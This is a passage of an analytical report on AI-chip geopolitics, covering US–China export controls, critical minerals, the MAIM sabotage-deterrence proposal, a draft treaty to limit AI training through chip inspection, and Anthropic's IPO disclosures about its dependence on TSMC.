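Leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold is low. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. ByteDance runs such systems on the same kinds of chips that train language models, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from outside whether a rented cluster was being used for recommendations or for training a language model.

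### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

The H200 is an older Nvidia processor that is still good enough to train advanced models. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before sending them on to China. The United States probably requires this detour because its constitution forbids taxes on exports.

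Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters applied to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or 26 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 272,000 for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. If Nvidia had shipped all 879,000 at, say, $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $5.5 billion.

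Few of the licensed chips reached China. A Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. The company then stopped shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

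China's own government had blocked most of the trade by then. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. They would be worth about $15 billion, far more than Nvidia's sales for the quarter, so the figure may be too high or may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. Even half as many would exceed the roughly 200,000 AI chips that Huawei made in 2025. American officials had defended the sales partly as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Beijing evidently saw them the same way.

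### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that handle most of the business, because each newcomer gains most by joining the busiest one. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Iran's banks lost access to it in 2012.

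The idea that a state gains power when others depend on it is older than Farrell and Newman's work. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state could steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Farrell and Newman add that a country's position in the network can matter more than its size. The Netherlands, for example, has a small economy but can decide whether China gets EUV machines.

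Both effects appear in the chip trade. Under its new guidance, TSMC must examine Chinese customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, and Washington learns from exporters' licence applications who wants which chips and how many. China similarly learns about foreign industry when it asks who will use its graphite and rare earths, and for what.

A state that uses such power gives its target a reason to escape. Suppose that a cut-off would cost China *D*, that China expects one in any given year with probability *p*, and that supporting an inferior domestic industry costs *c* a year. Building that industry makes sense if

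p × D > c

Suppose China would lose D = 100 from a cut-off and would have to spend c = 10 to build its own supply. If it thinks a cut-off has a 5 per cent chance of happening, its expected loss is 5, which is less than c, so it keeps buying abroad. After one real cut-off it might put the chance at 30 per cent, which raises its expected loss to 30, so it builds. Controls also reduce c, because they give Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought abroad. Lifting the controls does not undo this, since China now knows that they can return. This largely explains why Beijing left the H200s in Hong Kong.

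Countries targeted by export controls have a motive to escape them, but they do not always succeed. The Soviet Union, for example, spent decades copying American chips and never caught up. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, says that America's denial of chip technology crippled Soviet precision weapons and caused the Soviet Union to lose the Cold War. The second claim overstates the importance of chips. China is better placed than the Soviet Union was because it has a huge home market for chips, commercial companies that need them, and engineers who have worked for TSMC and ASML.

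### How far China has got

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, China, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should need less, since it knows that the method works and employs people who have done it before. But it still has to make mirrors as good as Zeiss's, and then run the machine reliably enough to make money.

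For now Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, prints its finest chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.3, the best older machines can print lines 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm wide, and ASML's standard EUV machines can print lines 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm wide. A 7 nm-class chip has lines about 20 nm wide, so with the older machines SMIC has to print each of its finest layers in several passes. Every extra pass costs money and adds a chance of misalignment.

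The method works up to a point. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor on an improved version of its 7 nm process, which was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC began mass production at 5 nm in 2020, so SMIC was more than five years behind.

China makes advanced chips only in small volumes. It has about 11 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm, according to the OECD, and some of that is at TSMC's fab in Nanjing. SMIC's 5.4 per cent share of foundry revenue comes largely from older chips. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its main AI processor in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025, about three times its output of AI chips of all kinds in 2025. A shortage of memory may limit Huawei's output even if SMIC can make the processors, because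 the December 2024 controls cut Chinese companies off from foreign high-bandwidth memory and Chinese substitutes are still new.

Chinese demand for foreign chips shows that the country still depends heavily on them. The 3.4 million chips in the American licence applications are 17 times Huawei's output for 2025. Buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need, so the true gap is smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to undermine this conclusion. After four years of broad controls, some of China's chip designers were still relying on TSMC and Samsung.

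Farrell and Newman's theory therefore explains China's goals better than it predicts how soon China can reach them. Self-sufficiency was official policy before 2022, and China might have built its own industry without the controls, but Chinese companies mostly preferred foreign chips and tools while they could buy them freely. The controls made these companies' survival depend on a government goal they had largely been able to ignore.

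### China's leverage over minerals

China's strength in minerals depends less on geology than its market shares suggest. Akimitsu compares reserves, production and refining, and finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated of the three and refining is the most. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100 on the concentration index and graphite processing 8,649, corresponding to Chinese shares of about 90 and 93 per cent. Gallium has no deposits of its own. Refiners recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so any country with a large alumina plant could produce some.

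Other countries mostly haven't developed their own supplies of minerals such as rare earths and gallium, because China sells them cheaply and could lower its prices again to ruin a new competitor. In July 2025 the American government responded to this risk by guaranteeing MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, a minimum price for ten years. The company's new magnet factory should start up in 2028. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a gallium project in Western Australia that could supply about a tenth of world demand.

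China's threat to restrict rare earths remains effective until such plants open. China introduced its rare-earth licences in April 2025, and by May Ford had closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked magnets. After China broadened its controls that October, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, within about six weeks of issuing it. Tariffs and farm exports were part of the same bargain, so rare earths don't fully explain the suspension. Still, Chinese protests had not won a comparable concession in the previous three years of chip controls.

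The minerals matter less directly for AI. A processor contains hardly any gallium, which is used mainly in radio, radar and power-conversion chips. Rare-earth magnets are used in the motors of chipmaking machines and hard drives. A ban would hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it slowed a data centre, but China can use the harm to those industries to bargain over AI chips.

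### Neon, quartz and helium

Wars and storms have interrupted the supply of three chipmaking materials since 2022. Nobody aimed these interruptions at chipmakers, so they are a fairly clean test of how long the industry takes to adapt.

The lasers in deep-ultraviolet machines need neon. EUV machines don't, but fabs still use deep-ultraviolet machines to print some layers of every leading-edge chip. Russian steelworks captured crude neon as a by-product, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it. Reuters reported in March 2022 that the two companies had supplied 45 to 54 per cent of the world's chip-grade neon, but by then both had stopped production. The price in China had already risen from 400 yuan a cubic metre in October 2021 to 1,600 yuan by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022.

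Chipmakers held enough neon to last from a few weeks to several months, and no large one had to close for lack of it. By October 2022 SK Hynix was getting 40 per cent of its neon from a South Korean steelworks. Switching suppliers was easier because neon is in the air everywhere and purifying it takes far less skill than making a chip. Companies had also begun to recycle neon and look for other suppliers after its price rose about sevenfold around Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. That shock made the later one less harmful, as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict.

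When a hurricane stopped quartz production at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in 2024, it threatened a larger share of supply. Common estimates are that the town supplies 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz pure enough for chipmaking. But Sibelco, the larger of the two producers there, found only minor damage and restarted about two weeks after the hurricane. Wafer makers drew on their stocks, and the stoppage had no clear effect on wafer prices. This is weak evidence that the quartz is replaceable, because stocks were enough to cover such a short stoppage. If the deposit were lost, wafer makers would need synthetic quartz or other mines, which might not be able to replace it and would probably take years to do so.

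A helium shortage looked more dangerous, because liquid helium slowly boils away and a shipping container keeps it for only about six weeks. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of liquefying natural gas, and normally ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war closed in 2026. The closure also hit Taiwan's electricity supply, nearly half of which comes from gas. Taiwan had been buying more than a quarter of its gas from Qatar, and its tanks hold less than two weeks' supply.

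TSMC may have paid more for helium and gas, but its advanced lines still ran full in the second quarter of 2026, and its profit set a record in the third. This is partly because helium, like gallium, is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so in a partial shortage a fab can outbid laboratories, welders and other users, who go without. Taiwan can similarly outbid poorer countries for gas. This somewhat weakens Akimitsu's argument that the danger lies in lost supply. Losing a third of the world's supply does little to the users willing to pay the most, though losing all of it would stop them too.

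China's mineral ban is limited in the same way. If China refuses to sell gallium to the United States but sells it to others, some of that gallium will reach American buyers through third countries at a higher price. To be fully effective, the ban would also have to cover those countries, as China's October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods tried to do for rare earths.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce its partners' exposure to this kind of pressure. Signatories promise to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also promise to seek joint investments, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which mainly means China. Voice of America reported that the declaration had 25 signatories by November 2026, including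 the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan, which few of the signatories recognise as a state, takes part as a "Non-Signatory Participant" and endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States in January.

The Pax Silica declaration is a statement of intent with no penalties, and it does not require members to hold stocks of critical materials. Oil importers went much further after the 1973 embargo. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to 90 days of their net oil imports and have agreed to share supplies in an emergency. A similar duty for gallium or rare-earth magnets would be cheap, because the quantities are small, and it would take away much of China's power to cause a sudden shortage.

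The partnership's members also have reason to wonder how far it protects them from American export controls. Singapore signed at the launch, but in November 2026 the new chip rule listed it, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as a country where most buyers of advanced chips need an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the reason is the risk that chips will be diverted to China. That concern may well be justified, but a government whose chip supply is subject to an American licence will draw some of the same conclusions that China did.

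### Fast leverage and slow leverage

A supply cut-off does harm for roughly the time it takes to find a replacement, minus the time that stocks last. The estimates below are rough, and those for minerals assume that governments keep supporting new plants.

| What is withheld | Who can withhold it | When it starts to hurt | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands, under American pressure | After years, as rivals move ahead | Until 2030 or later for China |
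| Leading-edge foundry work | The United States, through TSMC and Samsung | Within months | At least five years at equal quality |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | Within weeks | Three to five years for most needs |
| Gallium | China | Within months | Two to five years |
| Purified neon | No single country any longer | Within months | Under a year |

The American side's strongest measure, the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China, does harm that grows over years. Chinese factories can keep running the machines they already have, but SMIC stays close to where it was while TSMC moves from 5 nm to 3 nm to 2 nm. China's restrictions on rare earth exports, its strongest measure, work within weeks because manufacturers use up rare-earth magnets every day, but they lose force as refineries open elsewhere. China has therefore been able to win quick concessions on rules such as the Affiliates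 Rule, while the ban on EUV machines has stayed in place throughout.

The difference also affects how long the truce is likely to last. Each side can hurt the other, and both have mostly chosen not to. If the new magnet and gallium plants open on schedule, China will have much less leverage by about 2030, and unless its EUV project succeeds by then, it will still lack the machines it most wants. If the Chinese government foresees this, it has reason to trade its mineral leverage now for something lasting, such as access to chipmaking tools, while the United States has reason to stall until the plants are running. Extending the truce two months at a time therefore suits Washington better than Beijing, so it is somewhat surprising that China has agreed to this.

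## Two proposals for restraining AI that depend on concentrated chipmaking

Governments have so far used chokepoints in the chip supply to get ahead of one another. Two proposals published in 2025 would instead use the exposure of AI hardware to stop any country from building superintelligence too soon. One relies on each state's fear of sabotage, and the other on a treaty with inspectors. Both would be harder to implement if the leading powers had secure chip supplies of their own.

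### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the sabotage proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to build a superintelligence that might let it dominate everyone else, rival great powers would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state knows this about the others, so none has much to gain from trying to take sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

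Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before anyone finishes it, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The possible measures range from covert interference to open military attack, and states would explain the order of escalation in advance so that a rival could back down early. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people.

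MAIM works only while every state's AI projects stay vulnerable. Its supporters therefore advise governments not to protect those projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Data centres and developers' computer systems are the main targets, but Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years".

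### What critics say about red lines and delay

This kind of threat needs a line that both sides can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, makes a similar case in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that AI systems get better at research gradually, so a state can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

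Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the comparison doesn't help much with observation, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while few outsiders would notice an AI project crossing a threshold inside a data centre.

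MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept advancing. A delay of a few months would do little to deter a state that expects to win permanent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite another version of this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, who argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so states may as well try.

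Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would make a determined state spend heavily on protection, push it towards less risky methods and expose its intentions. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on verification. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the length of each delay very important.

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the parallel with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the second objection is convincing, because sabotage that stops a project works whether or not anyone learns who did it.

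In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war explains why a declining state might attack, questions the need for sabotage. He argues that even a state with AGI could not safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never rehearse so complicated an attack and the rival could hide, move and multiply its weapons. If leaders accepted this, they would fear losing the AI race less. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. One of his ways to prevent attacks is to strengthen or conceal AI facilities so that an attack looks futile, whereas MAIM asks states to leave those facilities exposed.

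### Whether fabs at home weaken the threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises the United States to build AI chip fabs at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its supply. It even proposes the share of AI chips made domestically as a measure of national competitiveness. But a state with a safe supply can recover from sabotage faster. If every new chip goes to replace a lost one,

recovery time = chips lost ÷ chips delivered each year

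Suppose sabotage destroys 500,000 chips in a country that normally receives a million a year, 90 per cent of them from Taiwan.

| Supply after the sabotage | Deliveries a year | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan keeps delivering | 1,000,000 | 6 months |
| Taiwan's deliveries stop, and the country makes 10 per cent of its chips | 100,000 | 5 years |
| Taiwan's deliveries stop, and the country makes 25 per cent | 250,000 | 2 years |
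| The country makes all its own chips | 1,000,000 | 6 months |

TSMC's Arizona factories might meet roughly a quarter of American demand in 2030. At that level, a rival that could also stop Taiwan's deliveries would still have a serious threat. If domestic factories met all American demand, the rival could threaten only a half-year setback, which may be too short to deter anyone.

There is still a good argument for combining the two policies. While American AI depends on Taiwan, blockading the island is one of the easiest ways for China to slow American AI, and a blockade could start a much larger war. Fabs in Arizona would make a blockade less useful and leave remote data centres as the main targets. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore consistently want to keep the American economy safe while leaving American AI projects vulnerable.

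Rivals might still see a secure chip supply as preparation for a race. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects. The two parts of the strategy are therefore compatible while the United States makes only some of its own chips, but become less so as it gets closer to making all of them.

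### The draft treaty

MIRI proposed to fix MAIM by drawing the line much earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip fabrication or large collections of chips. In November 2025 its researchers turned this idea into a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit slightly below what many near-frontier models of 2025 used, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. These restrictions could last decades.

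Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared site open to inspectors. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful training operations a second, so the time needed to reach the banned level is

16 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

100,000 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10,000 seconds, or less than 3 hours

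A large data centre could therefore break the limit in an afternoon. This is why the treaty covers existing chips as well as new ones, and gives governments 120 days to find and declare the ones they already have.

Under the treaty, inspectors would track each new chip from the fab to a declared data centre. The table lists the steps Scher and colleagues propose monitoring and what inspectors could learn at each.

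| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | How many AI processors anyone could equip |
| Processor fabrication | Mostly TSMC, with two or three plants on the main process | How many processors exist |
| Packaging and testing | Mostly TSMC for the packaging | How many finished AI chips work |
| Server assembly | Several companies, many of them Taiwanese | Where the chips are going |
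| EUV machines | ASML | Whether someone is equipping an undeclared fab |

Inspectors could check these counts against one another. If each processor needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers have shipped eight million stacks, packaging plants should be able to account for about a million processors. A large gap would mean that someone had hidden chips or was holding back memory. Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting with uranium.

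Such checks are practical because there are few factories to visit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip industry with the nuclear industry. Each nuclear good under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips because they carry large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. The main exception to this concentration is China's own chip industry, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge already produces some notable AI chips. They still consider monitoring quite feasible.

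The treaty would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would regain access to processors that American export controls now block. But every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment would need the approval of an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, but a country with a fab could keep making them long after leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues particularly want to stop a country from joining, building its own chip industry and then withdrawing. For the same reason, the council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making them.

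Read literally, the equipment rule would let China veto any shipment of lithography machines to Phoenix. An American government that followed the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to build fabs at home could hardly accept that, and would probably want to finish the fabs before signing.

China would not let Taiwan join the treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

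Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian AI are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would have to examine a state's military and commercial secrets. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by limiting the size of training runs whatever their purpose, but inspectors would still have to see training code and data.

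Inspectors would have an even harder job if existing models could do dangerous AI research, because they would then have to monitor how people use those models as well as what new models people train. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that models were not yet capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of leading developers' research, so the treaty would probably now need inspectors to monitor use as well. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments lack the political will for their plan. Some AI developers have since called for a slower pace, which is a much smaller step than a halt lasting decades.

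### A window that closes as chipmaking spreads

Inspectors could travel less if chips reported how they were used. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting AI through its hardware and found that those a treaty would need most, such as counters built into chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

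1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years at the earliest

4 + 4 = 8 years at the latest

Work that began when the review appeared in April 2026 would produce results between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies they can influence make all the best chips. Ansari argues that this window is narrowing, mainly because China is building its own chip industry, and that it may last about as long as the engineering takes.

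No one has measured the window. The foundry market as a whole is not becoming less concentrated, since TSMC's share reached a record in 2026, but Ansari's argument depends on China. People close to China's EUV project expected working chips in about 2030, and large-scale production would take longer. On that schedule, the window might stay open until the early or middle 2030s, which leaves little or no time to spare.

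The draft treaty depends less on this timetable because it could start with inspectors in data centres and add features to chips later. Scher and colleagues hope that owners could refit existing chips within one or two years of the technology working, if inspectors already know where the chips are. But they agree that delay is risky, because the supply chain may spread out and states may build secret data centres.

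The size of cluster that inspectors need to watch for could also fall sharply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research. Ansari adds that developers have begun to train small models across data centres on different continents, which makes large clusters less necessary. This kind of control therefore requires other measures as well as concentrated chipmaking.

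### Secure supply against enforceable limits

Spreading chipmaking across more countries would protect the supply of chips from a war over Taiwan, but it would also make limits on AI harder to enforce. If a country makes its own chips, others can't cut off its supply when it breaks an agreement. Belfield would make access to chips the reward for accepting safety rules, and the draft treaty does much the same, but that reward means little to a country that can make its own.

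Each government's interest depends on which proposal it expects to live under.

| | Under MAIM | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | End its own dependence and prolong China's | Keep chipmaking concentrated, with some fabs at home in case the treaty fails |
| China | End its own dependence and prolong America's | Keep building its own industry unless it trusts the treaty to keep chips coming |
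| Taiwan | Remain indispensable, at the risk of becoming a target | Remain indispensable, and accept limits on production |
| Countries with little AI | Keep the leaders' supplies exposed | Keep chipmaking concentrated if they fear superintelligence more than dependence |

Under MAIM, the United States and China each want a secure chip supply while the other stays exposed, and they can't both have this. If both build secure supplies, chipmaking becomes less concentrated and each side's threats get weaker. MAIM could therefore weaken the deterrence it depends on, although data centres would remain vulnerable for much longer than the chip supply.

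Under the treaty, both governments would have a reason to keep chipmaking concentrated, but only while they trusted each other to stay in it. China would concede more, because it would have to stop short of self-sufficiency and rely on factories and machines in countries friendly to the United States. After years of export controls, Beijing would want strong guarantees. Regular chip deliveries would help, and so would the cap on training, because cutting off America's chip supply would no longer do much to change who led in AI. Taiwan would be somewhat safer as a result.

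Smaller countries have mixed interests. The treaty would allow remote shutdown where the executive council could not verify compliance, and Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states switch off importers' hardware. A country that accepted this would be trusting Washington and Beijing with its computing supply, and could not easily build its own chip industry if they abused that trust.

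The conflict is less severe if governments spread fabs across more sites without adding independent producers. TSMC's Phoenix fabs would keep some chips coming if Taiwan's stopped, but they belong to the same company and depend on the same Dutch machines, so inspectors would have only a few more buildings to visit. A separate Chinese supply chain, with its own lithography machines, would weaken enforcement far more. Extra American fabs would still make it easier for the United States to leave a treaty, so China would want a say in how many there were.

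Governments could prepare for inspection before they agree on a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy and cheap to inspect, and chip factories could follow similar guidelines. Most of the Phoenix campus is still unbuilt, so adding cameras, sealed storage and chip registration there would cost much less now than after the production lines are running.

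## Anthropic's stock-market filing and how AI developers handle the dependence

AI developers depend on chips that pass through these chokepoints, whatever governments decide about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to describe that dependence when it applied to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, nearly five months after submitting a confidential draft. A Form S-1 describes a company's business, finances and risks to American investors before its first share sale. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

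### What Anthropic told investors

A handful of mostly East Asian companies supply the chips and memory for much of Anthropic's computing power, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic lists factories at full capacity, conflict in the Taiwan Strait, earthquakes and trade restrictions among the threats to its supply, according to *Anthropic力拚11月底掛牌 示警先進晶片高度集中台灣恐衝擊營運* (三立新聞網). Anthropic also warns that South Korean and American companies are not making enough high-bandwidth memory, according to *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026).

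On Taiwan, *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors a war, a blockade, tariffs or economic coercion could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Most estimates of how long recovery would take are similar. Anthropic also says that American export controls have already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world.

These warnings show that Anthropic knows about the danger, but not how likely its managers think it is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document, describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate. Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of what it expects.

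The draft prospectus put the company's potential computing commitments at up to $750 billion, according to Li (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab*, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so the lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue at that rate:

750 ÷ (4 × 16.8) ≈ 11

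Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would quickly reduce profits.

Most of this money is for computers that do not exist yet. Peterson (2026), an investment analyst, estimates from Anthropic's deals that its computing capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. The industry measures large data centres by the power they draw. At least 93 per cent of the capacity at the end of the decade must therefore come from chips delivered after the start of 2026.

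Anthropic also leases chips directly instead of relying on a cloud company to find them. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The news site Forkast puts this financing at $71 billion, which does not appear as debt on Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, protects lenders against a fall in the chips' value on about $30 billion of the debt. War would make that guarantee less necessary for chips already installed, because they would become scarcer and more valuable, but the guarantee would not help with chips that had not arrived.

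Other companies disclose their dependence less fully or from a different position in the supply chain. Nvidia's annual reports name TSMC and Samsung as its foundries and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory as suppliers, and list tension over Taiwan among the risks. Cerebras, a much smaller chip designer, had a more immediate problem, since two customers accounted for 84 per cent of the money customers owed it in June 2024, according to the *Risk Factors* in its filing that year. Amazon did not say who manufactured its 3 nm Trainium3 chip when it introduced the chip in December 2025, as Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) noted. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027, so investors have no comparable filing from Anthropic's closest competitor.

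### Which deals reduce dependence on Taiwan

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's processors. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and in November it promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which would run Claude on Nvidia chips. By June 2026 it had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the filing from public records.

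Using several chip families protects Anthropic against a faulty design, a price rise or a dispute with one supplier. Investors favor using several vendors. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) asked for a credible plan to do so after 2029 and counted the lack of one as a risk. But TSMC makes and packages almost all the chips in the three families, as *Compute and supply chain* notes, so a developer with three vendors may still depend on one manufacturer.

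OpenAI is in much the same position. In October 2025 it agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors and to develop 10 gigawatts of its own chips with Broadcom. A custom chip can be cheaper to run and reduces what a developer pays Nvidia. But TSMC makes AMD's processors, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

Long commitments mainly secure a developer's place in the queue. Nvidia does the same with its own suppliers, and in November 2025 it reported about $50 billion of commitments to them. While TSMC's production lines are full, an early order gets its buyer chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but it helps little if the lines stop.

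An AI developer reduces its dependence on TSMC more by changing who manufactures its chips than by changing who designs them. Forkast reports that Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about making custom chips on Samsung's 2 nm process. Forkast presents this as a way to rely less on Google's chips, but a source outside TSMC would be the larger benefit. That benefit would depend on which factory Samsung used, since its new one in Texas is much safer from a war in East Asia than those in South Korea. Palazzolo and Gardizy report in *Anthropic in Talks to Buy AI Chips From U.K. Startup* that Anthropic has also discussed buying chips from a British start-up. The start-up would almost certainly have to hire a foundry, so the deal would reduce Anthropic's exposure to such a war only if the foundry were not TSMC.

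Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI developer xAI, has the most ambitious plan. In November 2025 he said Tesla would probably have to build its own enormous fab, which he called a "terafab", because suppliers could not make enough chips. He spoke of starting at 100,000 wafers a month, about four times the output assumed above for each of TSMC's Phoenix fabs. In January 2026 he said the plant would make processors and memory and package them in the United States, partly to protect against geopolitical risk.

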